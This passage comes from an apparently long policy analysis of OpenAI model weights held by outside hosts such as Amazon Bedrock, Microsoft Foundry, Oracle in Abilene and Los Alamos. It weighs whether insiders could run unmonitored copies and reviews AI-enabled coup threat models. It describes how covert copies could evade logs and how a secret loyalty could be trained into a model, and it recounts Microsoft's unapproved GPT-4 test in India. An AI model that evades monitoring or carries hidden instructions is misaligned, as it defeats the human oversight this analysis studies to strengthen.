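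The second proposal, published on October 21, would make inference providers secure their own systems. OpenAI wanted the same duty for developers, users and deployers (organizations that serve models or AI applications to end users). Amazon would be an inference provider on Bedrock, as would Microsoft in Foundry. Each would have a legal duty to secure the servers that hold OpenAI's weights, and a regulator could ask Amazon directly about its engineers.

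This would close a gap, because neither state law lets a regulator do it now. It would also suit OpenAI, which would share legal responsibility for weights it has handed to other companies. That benefit isn't a reason to reject the idea, because Amazon, not OpenAI, controls who can log in to Bedrock's servers.

Rented data centers fit the definition less well, because an inference provider both hosts and runs models. In Abilene, Oracle supplies the machines and OpenAI runs the models, so OpenAI could count as the inference provider and Oracle could fall outside all four groups. Crusoe and Lancium are even further from running a model. A law built on that definition could miss an Oracle technician who works directly on the servers, even though it would cover an Amazon engineer who never goes near one.

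## Whether outside hosting weakens control over the models

If nobody has screened the person who fixes a leak beside the racks, that matters only if someone in that position could do something harmful with a model. The worry is easier to test when laid out as an argument:

1. Some people outside OpenAI can reach the weights of its models, or run them.
2. They could use an outside copy without leaving a record that OpenAI can see.
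3. OpenAI's published access rules bind mainly its own people.
4. So a small group outside OpenAI could use a frontier model unobserved.

The fourth step does not follow from the second. The second is about what OpenAI can see, while "unobserved" means that nobody would notice.

### Why secret use would matter

In a 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. People who attempt a coup today need soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove the need for their cooperation.

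The report describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that others then trust. Or a few senior people could gain power through exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, weapons development and strategy.

Davidson and colleagues worry mainly about heads of state, military leaders and the people who run AI projects. Their argument extends fairly easily to the executives of a hosting company that has its own copy of the weights and a great many accelerators, but much less easily to a technician who replaces network cards.

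Exclusive access also requires a model that others don't have. Anyone can buy access to GPT-6 Astra, so an Amazon engineer who ran it secretly would gain only a version without the usual filters and records. A criminal could still find that useful, but it would not give the engineer abilities that others lack. The argument about coups applies better to unreleased models, which have been on Oracle's machines in Abilene and in OpenAI's research storage on Azure. It hardly applies to the outdated copy of o3 at Los Alamos.

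A secret loyalty can be a problem even in a model that everyone uses. Microsoft's systems already fine-tune OpenAI's models for customers, so Microsoft has the tools to change how a copy behaves. In theory, an insider could train a hidden instruction into the copy that a government agency relies on. OpenAI could check for this by comparing a fingerprint of the host's files with its own, but only if the host let OpenAI see the files it was actually running.

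### Who could run a copy

The usual objection to the first premise is that cloud companies keep themselves out of their customers' systems. This objection is a good one for Abilene, where OpenAI probably controls the logins and Oracle's staff would need a physical attack or altered firmware to read the weights.

That reply is weaker for a company that holds the weights. Amazon itself runs OpenAI's models on Bedrock, so no tenant boundary keeps it away from them. Amazon has chosen to stop its operators from signing in to Bedrock's newer servers, but it could presumably change that rule.

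Another objection is that stolen weights are useless without suitable hardware and software. That is an obstacle for a technician who walks out with a drive, although one with money and skilled friends could overcome it. But a company that sells the model already has everything it needs installed, so its staff could start another copy on the company's own machines without stealing anything.

How easily they could hide it depends on how much they wanted to do. Suppose one copy fills a server with eight accelerators and can work on 100 tasks at once (a made-up figure, since the real one varies with the model and the task). In a building with 50,000 accelerators, about as many as the first one in Abilene:

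1 copy = 8 accelerators = 0.016% of the building, for 100 tasks

1,000 copies = 8,000 accelerators = 16% of the building, for 100,000 tasks

A small team could pass off a single extra server as a test machine, but not a sixth of the building, because paying customers would be waiting for that capacity and someone would have to explain the lost revenue. Hiding enough computing power to plan a cyberattack would therefore be much easier than hiding enough to replace a ministry's staff.

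The first premise is true of the companies that hold weights. How many of their individual employees it is true of is unknown.

### Whose records would show it

OpenAI looks for misuse with classifiers, automated analysis and human review. Its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a disclosure for an international reporting scheme, lists "taking action within the platform" among the company's responses to abuse. A copy that Microsoft runs in Foundry is on Microsoft's platform, and OpenAI doesn't receive the prompts. The second premise is therefore true of ordinary Azure customers, and there is no reason to think OpenAI sees more when the user is a Microsoft employee.

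The hosts keep their own records, though. Microsoft samples customers' prompts for signs of abuse, and large cloud companies generally log what their administrators do. An engineer who started an unapproved copy of Astra would probably leave traces in several systems run by colleagues who had no part in the plan. This is a strong reply to the argument in the case of one rogue employee, who would find it quite hard to use a frontier model for long without someone at the company being able to find out.

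The argument that logs would reveal an extra copy is less convincing if the people involved are senior. An executive could describe the copy as a confidential product test, and engineers who saw it in the logs would have no reason to object. Abuse monitoring that looks for suspicious customers might not cover an internal test. The logs would still show the copy, but someone outside the group would have to be suspicious and have permission to read them.

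A few senior people at a company or agency that holds the weights could probably use a model without OpenAI noticing, and perhaps without anyone else noticing if they kept the project small. This claim is much harder to defend for a lone technician or storage engineer.

### Contracts and laboratory rules

The third premise is true of what OpenAI has published, but OpenAI's contracts may well bind the hosts too. A cloud company that misused a model would risk a lawsuit and the loss of an enormous customer. Those risks give the company good reason to behave, but they do less to deter an employee who expects to get away with it. And OpenAI can enforce a contract only after it learns of a breach.

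At Los Alamos, the government's personnel rules are stricter than OpenAI's, which makes theft by an individual less likely than at a commercial data center. But insider-threat programs look for people who act against the institution's wishes. If senior officials ordered a new use of the model, the employees who carried it out would be following the rules. Davidson and colleagues worry about that kind of user. Because Venado is isolated, OpenAI would learn of the new use only if someone inside reported it.

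### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

There is one reported case of an outside company, in a hurry, using an unreleased OpenAI model without the approval required under the safety process it shared with OpenAI.

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review advanced models. In a submission for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said the companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in products. They had set up the process in 2021 and used it for several models, including GPT-4.

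In 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023, Microsoft tested the model on Bing users in India, who did not know which model they were using. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes an investigation by *The New Yorker*, which found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* gives a similar account, based on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*.

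OpenAI's board learned of the test by accident, when an employee mentioned it to one of the directors, Tasha McCauley, after a board meeting. Altman had attended the meeting but had not brought up the test.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first told *The New York Times* that the tests in India had not used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. The denial may have been an honest mistake. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had begun testing chatbots in India in late 2020 with a feature "based on earlier models". If engineers put GPT-4 into a test that was already running, a spokesman could easily have missed the change. Even an honest mistake would be a little worrying, because it would mean that Microsoft's public account of which model it was running was wrong until others challenged it.

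Microsoft has confirmed that the test took place. The claim that it lacked approval comes from insiders, but several journalists have reported it and the insiders' accounts agree.

The case supports the third premise more than the second. Someone at OpenAI evidently knew about the plan, because OpenAI advised against it, but OpenAI either had no way to stop it or was unwilling to. If OpenAI had been running the model for Microsoft, it could have refused the requests from Bing. The test is therefore moderate evidence that Microsoft was running its own copy of GPT-4 months before the public release, which would mean that OpenAI has at least once let Microsoft have the weights of an unreleased model.

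Microsoft also had final control over the launch of Bing's chatbot in February 2023. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*, OpenAI had warned that its early model might give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, and Microsoft released the chatbot anyway. It did give bizarre answers, though the harm was mostly to Microsoft's reputation.

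Both episodes are several years old, and the companies may have tightened the process since. Their public summary of the April 2026 contract doesn't mention the joint board, so it is unclear whether the board still has a say.

### Several holders as a check on one another

Outside copies could also make a seizure of power less likely, because they would keep OpenAI's leaders from having exclusive access to its best models. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers share their most advanced systems with several independent parties, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. A second organization with the same model could use it, without the first's permission, to find security holes that the first might exploit.

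The joint safety board offers some support for this view. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later found that it had approved only one. She could check his statement because a body that included another company had made the decision. Although the safety board failed to stop Microsoft in India, it made it harder for Altman to misinform OpenAI's directors.

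Still, that check came from a shared record of decisions, and Microsoft didn't need the weights to take part in it. Query access provides most of the benefits of sharing a model. In its April 2026 plan, OpenAI rejected a world in which advanced hacking abilities are "confined to a small number of selected organizations", and chose to let many more vetted defenders use its models without giving them copies. One important advantage of holding the weights is that OpenAI can't cut off an organization that has its own copy, which would matter a great deal if OpenAI's leadership were the threat.

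The current holders are not ideal watchdogs. Amazon and Google earn money from selling OpenAI's models, Microsoft owns a large stake in the company, and the US government is a customer. None is known to have a right to see how the others use their copies. Each new copy also gives thieves another chance to steal the weights. A few holders could provide a useful check if they had to report to each other or to an independent auditor. Having several holders who can see only their own systems mostly adds risk, except in the extreme case where OpenAI itself misuses a model and someone needs the means to resist.

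### GPT-4o on Azure after it left ChatGPT

An outside host can keep running an old model after OpenAI withdraws it from ChatGPT. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Three days later, an answer on Microsoft's support forum told a customer that the ChatGPT date did not affect standard deployments on Azure, which would continue until March 31. As of June, Microsoft's retirement schedule still listed the original May 2024 version of GPT-4o, with a retirement date of October 1. The March and October dates probably apply to different types of deployment. Azure was due to serve the model for more than seven months after ChatGPT users lost it.

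This is a mild example because Microsoft was not defying OpenAI, which had retired GPT-4o from only one product and was still offering it to programmers through its own API in February. But it shows that Azure's customers follow Microsoft's retirement schedule. Azure Government has a different schedule again.

Microsoft deliberately retires models slowly, because businesses don't want a model to disappear while their software depends on it. Under the policy in place in July 2025, Microsoft promised to keep a generally available model on Azure for at least a year after launch and to give customers at least 60 days' notice of its retirement. It then retired models region by region. Microsoft can presumably act much faster in an emergency, but these promises give it a reason to hesitate if OpenAI's concern is serious but uncertain.

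When Azure retires a model, requests to it return an error, but a customer can't tell from the error whether Microsoft has deleted the weights. A company might keep them in case it had to restore the service, or because nobody had cleaned up the storage. OpenAI has a reason to ask for deletion, since the European code generally requires a developer to protect a private model until it has securely deleted the weights.

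### Whether OpenAI could recall a copy

If OpenAI discovered that a simple trick made one of its models help with cyberattacks, it could correct or withdraw the model on its own service within hours. It would need varying amounts of help to do the same for copies held elsewhere. The contracts are private, so the entries below are inferences from who runs each system.

| Where the copy is | Could OpenAI switch it off alone? | Who would install a correction? | Could OpenAI confirm deletion? |
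|---|---|---|---|
| Rented servers in Abilene | Yes | OpenAI | Largely |
| Microsoft Foundry | Probably not | Microsoft | Only with Microsoft's help |
| Amazon Bedrock | Probably not | Amazon | Only with Amazon's help |
| Azure's air-gapped clouds | No | Someone with access to the network | Only through cleared staff |
| Venado | No | Someone with access to the network | Only through cleared staff |

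OpenAI's April 2026 plan addresses control after release in its fourth pillar, "Preserving visibility and control in deployment". OpenAI wrote that it must keep "post-launch levers" to respond when risks grow. It could block more requests, slow down or limit accounts, make users prove their identity again, move them to a lower tier of access or remove them. Customers who get more permissive models for security work would have to accept closer monitoring and report abuse.

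All of these levers act on users and their accounts, so they would work well against a criminal with a ChatGPT subscription. On Bedrock, however, Amazon controls account access, so OpenAI would have to ask Amazon to remove a customer. An engineer who started a private copy on her employer's machines might have no customer account to remove. OpenAI did not list recalling or disabling a copy of the weights as a lever.

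Two other parts of the plan come closer. OpenAI wrote that it was working with other companies, and with customers who do a lot of security work, so that "we collectively have insight" into possible abuse. It also suggested that the government lead a hub where AI companies, cloud providers and others could share warnings and "deploy urgent mitigations more quickly". If Microsoft and Amazon joined, the hub could get a correction onto their copies in hours. This would depend on their cooperation, which they would probably give, since neither wants to sell a model known to be dangerous.

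A technical control would be more dependable than asking a host to stop running a model. Confidential computing could require the host to get a key from OpenAI before running the weights, and OpenAI could refuse the key the next time a server restarted. A copy already in memory would keep running until then, unless the software also had to renew its permission every few hours. Microsoft and Amazon might not accept this arrangement, because a fault in OpenAI's key service could take down their customers' applications. The government would object even more strongly, because OpenAI could shut off a model during a military operation.
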